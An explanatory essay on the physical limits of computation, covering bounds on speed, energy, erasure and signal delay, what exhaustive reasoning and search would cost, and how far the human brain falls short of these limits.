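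Errors also limit how long a reversible computer can run on a fixed supply of energy. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that a small error probability ε per step introduces about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder per step, which take the same number of blank bits to correct. With one error in 10^15 steps, a computation of 10^20 steps would use only about five million blank bits. However small the error rate, though, the number grows in proportion to the length of the computation, so the computer needs a continuing supply of blank bits or must use energy to clear the used ones.

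### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's calculation treats every operation as a move to a fully distinguishable state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this is not necessary by describing a quantum computer that can run a program of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states.

The machine has quantum bits that hold the data and others that serve as a clock, counting the program steps it has run. Jordan starts the clock in a quantum combination of many readings, rather than one definite number, spread over a stretch about as long as the program itself. In the part of the state where the clock reads 500, the data have undergone exactly the first 500 steps, and likewise for every other reading. The whole combination then moves along the program like a broad wave. After one step, the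 wave still overlaps almost completely with its earlier position, so the machine's state has hardly changed. The state becomes fully distinguishable from the original only when the wave has moved by its own width.

A wave this broad would start with some of the program already done and end with some of it unfinished. Jordan solves this by adding idle steps before and after the program. In one of his examples, each end has twice as many idle steps as the whole program has steps, and measuring at the end gives the completed result at least 88 percent of the time.

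Since the machine passes through so few distinguishable states, it needs very little energy. The number of operations per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to the length of the program, so a long enough program can exceed the supposed limit by any factor. The steps stay in order even though the low energy makes the timing of each very uncertain, because the uncertainties are all linked.

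Jordan argued that energy alone does not limit computing speed, but he thought infinitely fast computers were unlikely because other facts about the world probably do limit it. One such limit may be the strength of the forces inside the machine. In his designs, longer programs need less energy while the forces stay the same, and the machine runs no faster. Making it run ever faster at a fixed energy would require forces that grow with the length of the program. A cap on their strength might therefore restore a speed limit, but this is an open question, as is whether the design could work despite noise.

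The speed of light and a limit on how densely quantum bits can be packed together give a firmer bound. Two bits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them. If they are about one atom apart, or 2 × 10^-10 meters, light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to cross the gap. Each bit could then take part in at most about 1.5 × 10^18 joint operations per second, and the 10^25 atoms in a kilogram could together perform around 10^43 per second. This bound is well below Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 and does not depend on energy, but it assumes matter of ordinary density.

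Jordan's argument leaves the Margolus–Levitin theorem intact but shows that the theorem does not imply a speed limit for every possible computer. Lloyd's figure still holds for machines in which each operation leads to a distinguishable state, a class that includes all conventional computers. For quantum computers in general, the figure is an estimate that rests on further assumptions.

### The limit from gravity

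Gravity also limits how much computation a device of a given size can do, because too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* combines this constraint with the Margolus–Levitin theorem. The most mass that fits inside a sphere without collapsing is proportional to the sphere's radius, not its volume, so the maximum number of operations per second is also proportional to the radius. A device twice as wide has eight times the volume but can do at most twice as many operations per second, because a larger device has to be less dense.

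Hsu's bound for a device 10 centimeters across is roughly 10^77 operations per second. Such a device would have several times the mass of Earth, so the bound is irrelevant to anything of ordinary density. Jordan's objection also applies to the bound, because Hsu started from the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

### Total budgets

Multiplying these rates by an amount of matter or energy and a length of time gives the most computation that the matter or energy could perform in that time.

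| Resources | Calculation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram for one second, Margolus–Levitin theorem | 4 × (9.0 × 10^16 J) / (6.63 × 10^-34 J s) × 1 s | 5.4 × 10^50 operations |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter for one second | 10^25 bits × 10^15 operations per bit per second × 1 s | 10^40 operations |
| Earth's mass for Earth's age, Bremermann's limit | (1.36 × 10^50 bits/s/kg) × (5.97 × 10^24 kg) × (1.43 × 10^17 s) | 1.2 × 10^92 bits |
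| The Sun's output for one year, Landauer's principle at 300 K | (3.83 × 10^26 W) × (3.16 × 10^7 s) / (2.87 × 10^-21 J) | 4.2 × 10^54 erasures |
| The observable universe since the big bang | ρc⁵t⁴/ħ (explained below) | about 10^120 operations |

Bremermann calculated that a computer with Earth's mass, running for Earth's age, could process slightly under 10^93 bits. He used his rounded-up rate and allowed for an age of up to 10 billion years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and modern values reduce the result to about 10^92 bits. Lloyd's rate of 4mc²/h would raise it to about 5 × 10^92 operations.

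Landauer's principle limits the number of erasures that a year of the Sun's output could power to the same order of magnitude as the number of operations the ultimate laptop could do in a few hours, even though that output equals the energy contained in 130 quadrillion kilograms of matter. The two limits differ because the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to energy that the computer keeps and reuses, while Landauer's principle applies to energy that it turns into heat. One joule held for a second allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations, but one joule turned into heat at room temperature allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A civilization with conventional computers would be restricted to the number of operations that Landauer's principle allows, but one with reversible computers could do more.

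The figure of about 10^120 operations for the universe comes from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*. He estimated the energy of all the matter that light could have reached since the big bang. The volume is about (ct)³, so the energy is about ρc²(ct)³, where t is the age of the universe and ρ is its average density. Dividing the energy by ħ (h/2π) gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total. With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic meter and an age of 10 billion years, the total is about 2 × 10^119. Lloyd also derived a second formula, (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. For the same age, this formula gives about 3 × 10^121. He deliberately left out small numerical factors, so the exponent of 120 could be off by one or two.

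By the second formula, a universe twice as old could have performed four times as many operations, because light would have had time to reach more matter. Lloyd estimated the corresponding memory at about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information. In the early 2000s, he generously estimated that all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Lloyd regarded 10^120 operations as an upper bound on what all the matter in the universe could have computed if it had been organized into a computer from the start. He also offered a more controversial interpretation, that the universe has performed that many operations by following the laws of physics. The upper bound is the relevant interpretation for an agent, and no agent could approach it. Most of the matter Lloyd counted is so far away that its light has had time to reach a single point, but no one has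 had time to gather the matter there and use it.

### Why a large mind is a slow one

These budgets leave out the time that signals take to travel inside the computer. Light travels 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second. If a processor performs a billion steps per second, information from 30 centimeters away is at least one step old, and information from three kilometers away is at least ten thousand steps old. Sandberg examined this problem in "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers. The faster the parts of such a mind run, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside. A fast mind must therefore be small for its parts to work closely together.

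Sandberg's figures for a computer made of solid diamond illustrate the problem. Its parts could switch at most about 10^15 times per second, since faster switching would take enough energy to break chemical bonds. Its radius could reach about 9,800 kilometers, somewhat larger than Earth's, before gravity crushed the diamond at its center. Light would take 0.065 seconds to cross it, and in that time each part could switch 65 trillion times. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the mass, giving the computer more total power but longer delays.

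A compact machine is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, so large computers have to spread out further. To use the Sun's entire output while staying at 300 K, a computer would have to radiate its heat from a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit, which light takes nearly half an hour to cross. The computer could perform the full 4 × 10^54 erasures per year, but not as a single train of thought in which each step depends on results from the far side.

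Making the computer denser shortens the time signals take to cross it. Sandberg considered matter as dense as a neutron star, which packs more than the Sun's mass into a ball about 10 kilometers in radius, but nobody knows whether such matter could hold stable patterns of information. Lloyd imagined compressing his one-kilogram computer into a black hole. It would still be limited to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but a signal could get around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so the whole machine could work on one step at a time. In the one-liter version, each bit could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed the machine. The black hole would store only about 4 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Whether anyone could program it or read its output, even in principle, depends on unsettled physics.

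How much the delay matters depends on the task. A search through many separate possibilities is easy to divide among distant processors, which need to send back results only at the end. A long calculation is hard to divide because each step needs the previous result. An agent the size of a solar system might therefore work more like a large organization than like one very fast thinker, with members who work mostly from local information and seldom hear from headquarters.

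The problem is worse on larger scales. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, imagine a civilization spread over a supercluster of galaxies that a message would take 326 million years to cross. They do not consider this fatal to a civilization with enough time, particularly if what it values, such as the happiness of its members, can be produced locally.

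### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues focused more on temperature. Landauer's minimum falls with the temperature of the surroundings, and the coldest surroundings generally available are in deep space, where radiation left over from the early universe keeps the temperature at 2.7 K. This radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the temperature will level off at 2.7 × 10^-30 K in about 1.4 trillion years, because the expansion itself produces a faint radiation that prevents further cooling.

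A joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. By this reasoning, the energy in Earth's mass alone would eventually allow more erasures than the energy in the whole observable universe allows now. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources, sleep until the universe is cold, and then start computing. Sandberg and colleagues called this aestivation, after the summer sleep of some animals, and suggested it might explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A civilization with reversible computers would have the same reason to wait, because correcting errors requires erasing bits.

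They recognized that the full factor of 10^30 is probably out of reach. As a computer gets colder, heat causes fewer errors, but below about 10^-8 K most errors come from quantum tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Further cooling does not reduce these errors. The universe will reach 10^-8 K in around 270 billion years. By their estimate, a civilization that ran its computers at that temperature, using the mass of a supercluster, could erase about 10^93 bits in total. Running close to 10^-30 K would allow about 10^115, but getting rid of the heat from each erasure would take 100 quadrillion years.

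*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that the reasoning is mistaken. It holds that the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy from erasures must go into that radiation, but the universe today is full of objects that are not in equilibrium with one another, and these can absorb it.

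In their example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine, which powers a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the colder object. This can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of erasures equals the pair's initial negentropy, measured in bits. The background temperature does not appear in the calculation, so waiting for it to fall does not allow more erasures.

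Waiting would pay only after a civilization had brought everything it could reach to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues worked out that case too. If an object with heat capacity C is at temperature T_R and the background is at T, the temperature difference can pay for at most

(C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures. When the background is at half the object's temperature, the second factor is about 0.3. When it is at a thousandth, the factor is about 992. A civilization that waited for the colder background would get some 3,000 times as many erasures from the object, which is the effect that Sandberg and colleagues described. One that instead used every small temperature difference as it arose would gain almost nothing from the cooling. Even so, a civilization in this position might avoid waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and using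 it as a new cold object. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter to build containers.

Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his position fairly, and his position depends on treating a store of energy as if it could do work but not absorb entropy, which is not true of most matter. But Bennett and colleagues' own model is simplified. It treats the background radiation as an infinite bath whose temperature follows a fixed schedule, and they say a more realistic account of the expanding universe might undermine both sides. They also leave open whether waiting would help even after everything within reach had come to the same temperature.

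## What exhaustive reasoning would cost

An agent reasons exhaustively when it reaches an answer by checking every possibility. This is the most direct way to pursue ideal rationality, because it requires no insight into the problem and overlooks nothing. But each element added to a problem multiplies the number of possibilities, so checking them all can take more computation than is physically possible, even for a fairly small problem.

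### Cherniak's truth-table machine

An ideally rational agent holds no beliefs that contradict one another. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, worked out how much computation it would take to check this with a truth table, which has one row for every way a set of simple statements could be true or false. Two statements, such as "it is raining" and "the street is wet", give four rows. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that rain always makes the street wet, and that the street is dry. None of the four rows makes all three beliefs true, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Each further independent statement doubles the number of rows, so n statements give 2^n rows.

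Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton and has been running since the big bang. He assumed that a proton is 10^-13 centimeters across, which light crosses in about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds, and that the universe is 20 billion years old. In that time the computer could check about 1.9 × 10^41 rows. This is enough to finish the table for 137 independent statements, which has 1.7 × 10^41 rows, but not the table for 138, which has 3.5 × 10^41.

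Cherniak's arithmetic is correct, and better data hardly change the result. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and a proton is about 1.7 times as wide as he assumed. With these values, the machine would already fail at 136 statements.

Some of his other assumptions are more debatable. One row per crossing is generous, since the machine has to test every belief against each row. But it needs the whole table only if the beliefs are inconsistent, because otherwise it can stop at the first row that makes them all true. The most important assumption is that the machine checks one row at a time. A truth table is easy to divide among many processors, and by Lloyd's estimate a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations per second. Even if each row took a thousand operations, it could check every row for 138 statements in about ten hours. The figure of 138 is therefore a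 limit on one extremely fast processor, and the physical limit is higher.

But it is not much higher, because every extra statement doubles the work. Cherniak estimated that an adult's mind holds about 2.3 million items, two million of them memories of particular events and the rest words, concepts, facts and goals. Most of these are not independent statements, but if even one in a thousand were, the truth table would have about 10^692 rows.

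Truth tables also cover only the simplest part of logic. Sentences with "all" and "some", such as "every prime number above two is odd", belong to first-order logic. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether such a sentence follows from a given set of premises. A program that searches through possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search may never end. Cherniak wrote that he could find no earlier discussion of whether an ideal agent's logical ability would have to exceed this limit too. An agent that had to settle every question of this kind would have to do something no computer can do with any amount of energy or time.

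### Transcomputational problems

Bremermann called a problem transcomputational if solving it requires processing more than 10^93 bits, his rounded-up figure for a computer with Earth's mass running for Earth's age. A standard example is testing a circuit with 309 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and one output. The inputs have 2^309 (about 1.04 × 10^93) possible combinations, so even that computer could not have tested them all. With the modern figure of 1.2 × 10^92 bits, 306 inputs are too many.

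The same thing happens with pictures. An 18 by 18 grid of black or white squares has about 3 × 10^97 possible patterns. With nine colors, a 10 by 10 grid is enough to pass the limit.

Another common example is the retina. Even if it had only a million light-sensitive cells, each either active or inactive, it could be in more than 10^300,000 states. People can still see, because the brain processes the image it receives and does not compare it with every image it might have received. Some writers have concluded from the number of states that processing the retina's signals as a whole is transcomputational, but a large number of possible inputs does not mean that any one of them takes many steps to process. The circuit and the grid are also transcomputational only if every case is checked.

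### How far a budget reaches

If a problem has d stages with b options at each, there are b^d combinations. With a budget of N operations, and only one operation per combination, exhaustive search can therefore reach a depth of

d = log N / log b.

For a truth table, b is 2 and d is the number of statements. For a board game, b is the number of legal moves and d is the number of half-moves (single moves by one player). Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who introduced the Go program AlphaGo, put b at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. The table shows the rule applied to several budgets.

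| Budget | Operations | True-or-false statements | Half-moves in chess | Half-moves in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers up to the early 2000s | 2 × 10^31 | 104.0 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter for one second | 10^40 | 132.9 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| The Sun's output for one year, conventional computers at 300 K | 4.2 × 10^54 | 181.5 | 35.4 | 22.8 |
| Earth's mass for Earth's age | 1.2 × 10^92 | 305.9 | 59.6 | 38.4 |
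| The observable universe since the big bang | 10^120 | 398.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| The same, multiplied by 10^20 | 10^140 | 465.1 | 90.7 | 58.4 |

The universe's budget would cover 398 statements, or about 78 half-moves of chess or 50 of Go. It is nearly 10^89 times the number of operations all computers had performed by the early 2000s, yet it covers less than four times as many statements. Multiplying it by another 10^20 would add only 66 statements, or 13 half-moves of chess or 8 of Go. So doubts about how physicists derive these budgets, such as Jordan's objection to Lloyd's figures, matter little here unless the budgets are wrong by an enormous factor.

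Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an early calculation of this kind in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black. A game of 40 moves each then has 10^120 lines of play, which happens to equal the universe's computational limit. Shannon wrote that a machine examining a million lines per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. This was a large understatement, since 10^120 lines at that rate would take about 3 × 10^106 years.

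Figures from Silver and colleagues give a similar total for chess. A game of 80 half-moves with 35 options at each has about 3 × 10^123 lines of play. Go, with 150 half-moves and 250 options at each, has about 10^360, so the universe's computing capacity would be too small by a factor of 10^240.

### Enumerating programs

The rule also applies to AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs.

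Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, calculated how far such a search could get using Leonid Levin's method, which runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If the program that correctly describes the environment is H bits long, it gets about 1/2^H of the time, and the search takes at most 2^(H+1) times as long as running that program alone. Özkural assumed that running the right program takes just one operation, and set the upper bound on the search equal to the universe's 10^120 operations. H can then be at most 397.6 bits, or about 50 letters of text at eight bits per letter. A search that starts with no prior information is not guaranteed to find a longer program.

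The assumption that the right program takes only one operation to run is very generous. If it took 10^20 operations, which is few for simulating anything complicated, the limit would fall by 66 bits to 331.

AIXI also has to plan. With two possible actions at each step, there are 2^h sequences of actions over the next h steps, and the agent would have to try each sequence against each program. For a fixed amount of computation, each extra bit of program length therefore means looking about one step less ahead. An agent that considered all programs of up to 200 bits could look slightly less than 200 steps ahead, even if it used the whole universe to compute a single decision.

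Özkural proposes incremental learning as a response to his own bound. The computation needed to find a program depends on how much the program adds to what the agent already knows, so an agent that reuses earlier discoveries can find much longer programs. Suppose a 1,000-bit program has ten parts of 100 bits each. An agent that can tell when it has found each part needs about 10^30 attempts per part, or 10^31 in total, while an agent that can recognize only the complete program needs up to 10^301.

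A lock with ten dials of ten digits works the same way. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries, but if nothing clicks until all ten are right, he may need ten billion. Scientists have often had similar feedback on partial progress. Astronomers could check Kepler's laws of planetary motion against observations long before Newton explained them. But some truths about the world may not be discoverable in separately testable steps, so incremental learning can get past the 398 bits only on problems that can be divided this way.

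### Quantum search

Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps. The computer starts in a combination of all the possibilities, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of a possibility's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will find it. Each step reverses the sign of the correct possibility's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average of them all. This raises the correct amplitude, by roughly 2/√N at first, and lowers the others. After about 0.8 × √N steps, a measurement will almost certainly give the correct possibility.

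The speedup cuts 2^n steps to 2^(n/2), so the same number of steps covers twice as many statements. With 10^120 steps, a quantum computer could check 797 statements for consistency, compared with 398 for an ordinary one. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about a possibility is to test it.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because Grover's steps must run in sequence. Dividing the search among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times as fast. The universe's budget is so large mainly because a vast number of particles work at once. Suppose each quantum computer performed 10^15 steps per second, the rate at which Lloyd estimated that bits in ordinary matter could change. Each would have completed about 4 × 10^32 steps since the big bang, and the budget would cover about 2 × 10^87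 such computers. Together they could search some 4 × 10^152 possibilities, enough for about 500 statements.

### Finding the answer without checking everything

The right answer can sometimes be found without checking every possibility, and Shannon's paper gives the game of Nim as an example. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can work out who can force a win by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. The player about to move can force a win unless every column has an even number of ones, in which case the opponent can.

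In a game of Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5 matches (011, 100 and 101 in binary), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by reducing the pile of 3 to 1, which leaves an even number of ones in every column. The same rule works for a hundred piles of up to 100 matches each. That game has about 10^200 possible positions, but finding a winning move requires looking at only 700 binary digits. By 1950, as Shannon noted, someone had built a machine that played Nim perfectly and so was an ideally rational Nim player, though it could do nothing else.

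Circuits with 309 inputs can be just as easy to verify. One such circuit adds two 154-digit binary numbers and an initial carry, and outputs only the final carry. It consists of 154 identical stages, each of which takes in one digit from each number and the carry from the stage before. Each stage has three inputs, so there are eight cases to check. If every stage handles its eight cases correctly and passes its carry to the next, the whole circuit must be correct. An engineer can therefore verify the design with 1,232 checks instead of 10^93.

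Beliefs also tend to have structure that makes them easier to check than by going through a full truth table. For example, an agent might believe the first of a thousand statements, believe that each one implies the next, and believe that the last is false. The truth table has about 10^301 rows, but the agent can find the contradiction in 999 steps by following the chain from the first statement.

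Programs called SAT solvers automate this kind of reasoning. When a solver can draw no more consequences, it guesses whether some statement is true and continues from there. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses were responsible and records a rule against combining them again. One such rule can eliminate an enormous number of rows. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and these problems can involve hundreds of thousands of statements.

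SAT solvers still fail on some small problems. One is to determine whether 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes, which involves 420 statements of the form "pigeon 7 is in hole 12". Anyone who can count sees immediately that this is impossible. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of inference most solvers rely on, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The problem is hard because of resolution, and a different method removes the difficulty.

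### Searching a game without playing every line

Chess has no known rule as simple as the one for Nim, but a machine can find the same move as an exhaustive search while examining far fewer positions. Shannon illustrated looking ahead with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. He scored the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should choose the first.

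A machine that has already worked out that White's first option is worth +1 can skip some of the positions under the other two. It can reject the second option as soon as it sees the reply that leads to −7, because Black's remaining replies can't make that option any better for White. If it also looks first at the −6 reply to the third option, it needs to examine only five of the nine positions. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search.

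The saving depends on the order in which the machine examines moves. According to University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results*, the best order reduces b^d positions to about b^(d/2), which doubles the depth a machine can reach, while the worst order saves nothing. Some game programs have come within about 50 percent of the smallest possible search. With the best order, the 3 × 10^123 lines of an 80-half-move chess game shrink to about 6 × 10^61, well within what the universe could compute. Proving that a move is perfect could still take more, since chess games can last much longer than 80 half-moves.

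Many lines of play lead to the same position, so finding the best move for each position would also take less work than examining every line. Shannon considered a "dictionary" of these moves but dismissed it as unfeasible because he estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp based his more careful estimate on a random sample of two million positions that he and his collaborators tested for legality.

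Recording whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss takes two bits, so a complete table for chess would take about 10^45 bits. The total would be somewhat larger in practice, because chess also has rules that declare a draw after repeated positions or 50 moves without progress. If each atom of ordinary matter stored one bit, the 10^45-bit table would have a mass of about 10^20 kilograms, a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A machine could fill it in by starting from the checkmates and working backward. Nobody is going to build such a table, but the laws of physics seem to allow it, even though chess has more lines of play than a computer made from the whole universe could have examined by now.

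In 2012, Hutter similarly suggested that the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player but probably not an optimal Go player. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are about 10^172 arrangements. Even if only one in a million were legal, a table of the legal ones would not fit into the universe. He added that it is easy to design a game that a computer made from everything within reach could not play optimally. But Nim has a shortcut despite its huge number of positions, and these games could have one that nobody has found yet.

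AlphaGo gave up the guarantee of perfect play. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could skip most moves and stop searching most lines of play early. In 2015 it beat the European champion five games to none, although it could examine only a negligible fraction of Go's 10^360 lines.

### Is Bremermann's limit a limit?

The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan argue in *Transcomputational Problems* (2015) that people can get around the limit by changing the algorithm, the kind of answer they accept, or the problem itself.

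One example of changing the algorithm is testing whether a number is prime. The obvious method is to divide it by every number from 2 up to its square root. For a 250-digit number, that means around 10^125 divisions, more than the universe could perform. Modern algorithms can test such a number within seconds on an ordinary computer. Factoring a number that is not prime seems to be much harder. In 2020, researchers needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core to factor one 250-digit number, though that is still far less than 10^125 divisions would take.

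Lipton and Regan also recount a story from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak about his first program, which was supposed to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square once. Before he ran it, he realized that trying every sequence of moves would take about 10^25 years. A rule from the 19th century usually finds a route without any search. At each step, it moves the knight to the square from which it can reach the fewest unvisited squares.

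An agent can change the answer it seeks by accepting one that is close to the best. It can also change the problem by using special features of the cases that actually occur. A road map, for example, has few places where roads cross without meeting, which makes many questions about it easier than the same questions about an arbitrary network.

Bremermann would probably have agreed with most of this, since he concluded in 1962 that sheer quantity of data processing would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. He presented his limit as a reason to look "for refinements, for tricks". Lipton and Regan's arguments show that the limit does not make a large problem unsolvable, but it still restricts the number of steps any method can take.

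### Worst cases and typical cases

For some problems, there may be no adequate shortcut. Checking whether statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" are consistent is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could be adapted to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to verify, including many in scheduling and code-breaking. Here "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

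Even a proof would concern only the hardest cases, and most of the cases an agent actually meets could still be easy. Researchers have studied this with random collections of statements, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The statements are usually easy to satisfy together when there are few per condition, and contradictions tend to be easier to find when there are very many. The hardest collections are concentrated around 4.3 statements per condition. But these random problems don't represent anyone's beliefs, so we can't tell from them how hard an agent's own problems would be.

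Mathematicians have also proved that some problems have no shortcut. Larry Stockmeyer proved that, for a certain class of logical formulas short enough to fit into 640 characters, any circuit that correctly decides every one of them needs more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. This result is much stronger than Cherniak's because it applies to every possible circuit design, not just to exhaustive search.

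Lipton and Regan point out that a small program might still correctly decide every formula that anyone could ever produce, and fail only on formulas that nobody would find without going through them all. They ask whether creating a transcomputational problem, one that takes more than 10^93 bits of processing to solve, might itself take more than 10^93 bits of processing. If so, no agent would ever come across one.

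Cryptography suggests that some problems can't be solved without an enormous amount of computation. Anyone can create a problem that appears extremely hard by flipping a coin 256 times to make an encryption key. There are about 10^77 possible keys. If an attacker has to try them one by one, and a conventional computer erases one bit per attempt, the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. With a good cipher, no known method is much faster on an ordinary computer. Quantum search would reduce the number of steps to about 3 × 10^38, but these would have to be largely sequential. Nobody has proved that the common ciphers lack a shortcut, so the evidence for their security is decades of failed attempts to find one.

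An ideally rational agent would have to get every case right, including the worst ones, and Church's theorem shows that no computer can do this even for first-order logic. Physical limits restrict an agent much less if it only has to answer particular questions. They rule out exhaustive search over more than about 400 true-or-false statements, or about 800 with the most favorable assumptions about quantum computers. Showing that a larger problem is out of reach altogether requires a proof that every method takes too many steps. Stockmeyer proved this for his formulas, but nobody has done so for most of the questions that matter to people.

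## How far the human brain is from the physical limits

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Its distance from the physical limits indicates how much more a machine of the same mass or power could compute in principle. That distance is enormous for speed and for computation per kilogram, but researchers disagree about how large it is for energy efficiency.

### How much the brain computes

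Researchers measure the brain's computing power by estimating how many FLOPs per second a computer would need to do the same tasks, since the brain does not itself work in FLOPs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making this estimate.

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which travel along a fiber to its junctions with other neurons (synapses). Around 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs about ten FLOPs to work out the effect of each arrival, including any learning, the total is about 10^15 FLOPs per second. Both inputs are uncertain, and he considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second plausible. Learning is one of the main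 unknowns. Several experts thought 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike would be enough to model it, but others were open to much higher figures.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which has about a million output cells. He assumed that each cell detects an edge or a movement ten times per second and that a computer needs 100 calculations to do this each time, which makes 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling this up by weight, volume or number of cells or synapses gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion, and neural networks that predict its actual signals need far more computation. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20.

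Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight. Those based on the visual cortex compare it with image-recognition programs, so they require a guess about how much of the visual cortex's work is recognizing images. He suggests that this share may be hard to define.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOPs per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These amounts would suffice, but a more efficient program might need less. He also stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

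The uncertainty makes no difference to the comparison with Bremermann's limit. Carlsmith's central estimate comes to about 7 × 10^14 FLOPs per second per kilogram, and the limit is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Even if each FLOP involved processing 10,000 bits, the brain would be 31 orders of magnitude below the limit. On the same assumption, it would be 21 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's lower figure for ordinary solid matter, 10^40 operations per second per kilogram.

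### How fast it runs

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and usually much less often, while computer chips take about a billion steps per second. The fastest axons carry signals at 100 meters per second, but signals in a computer's wires travel at about half the speed of light. The brain is roughly a million times slower in both respects, according to Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* on the forum LessWrong. Even chips are far from the physical limit, since Lloyd estimated that bits in ordinary matter could change 10^15 times per second.

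A person can recognize an object in about a tenth of a second. Each stage of processing takes around ten milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about ten stages in a row. That is enough because billions of neurons work at once.

A computer loses some of its advantage if it needs many steps to do the work of one spike. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, consider this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They suppose that transistors must switch 1,000 times in a row for each spike. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, and they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes per second, so a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They do not claim that 1,000 steps would be enough to simulate a neuron in full. The calculation also holds only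 if the machine has enough circuits to do the work of all the neurons in parallel, and enough power to run them.

Cannell calculates that a machine built like the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of 1,000 steps per second. If each step takes the same energy, running at a million steps per second would take 10 kilowatts, and a billion would take 10 megawatts. He suspects that the brain is slow because running slowly saves energy.

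### What 20 watts could pay for

At body temperature, 310 K, erasing a bit releases at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Dividing this by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOPs per second gives 7 million erasures per FLOP, so the brain seems to waste nearly all its energy.

But the FLOPs are those of a computer that imitates the brain, whereas Landauer's principle applies to the bits that the brain itself erases. Carlsmith compares inferring one from the other to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which works only if the old bridge is made of brick.

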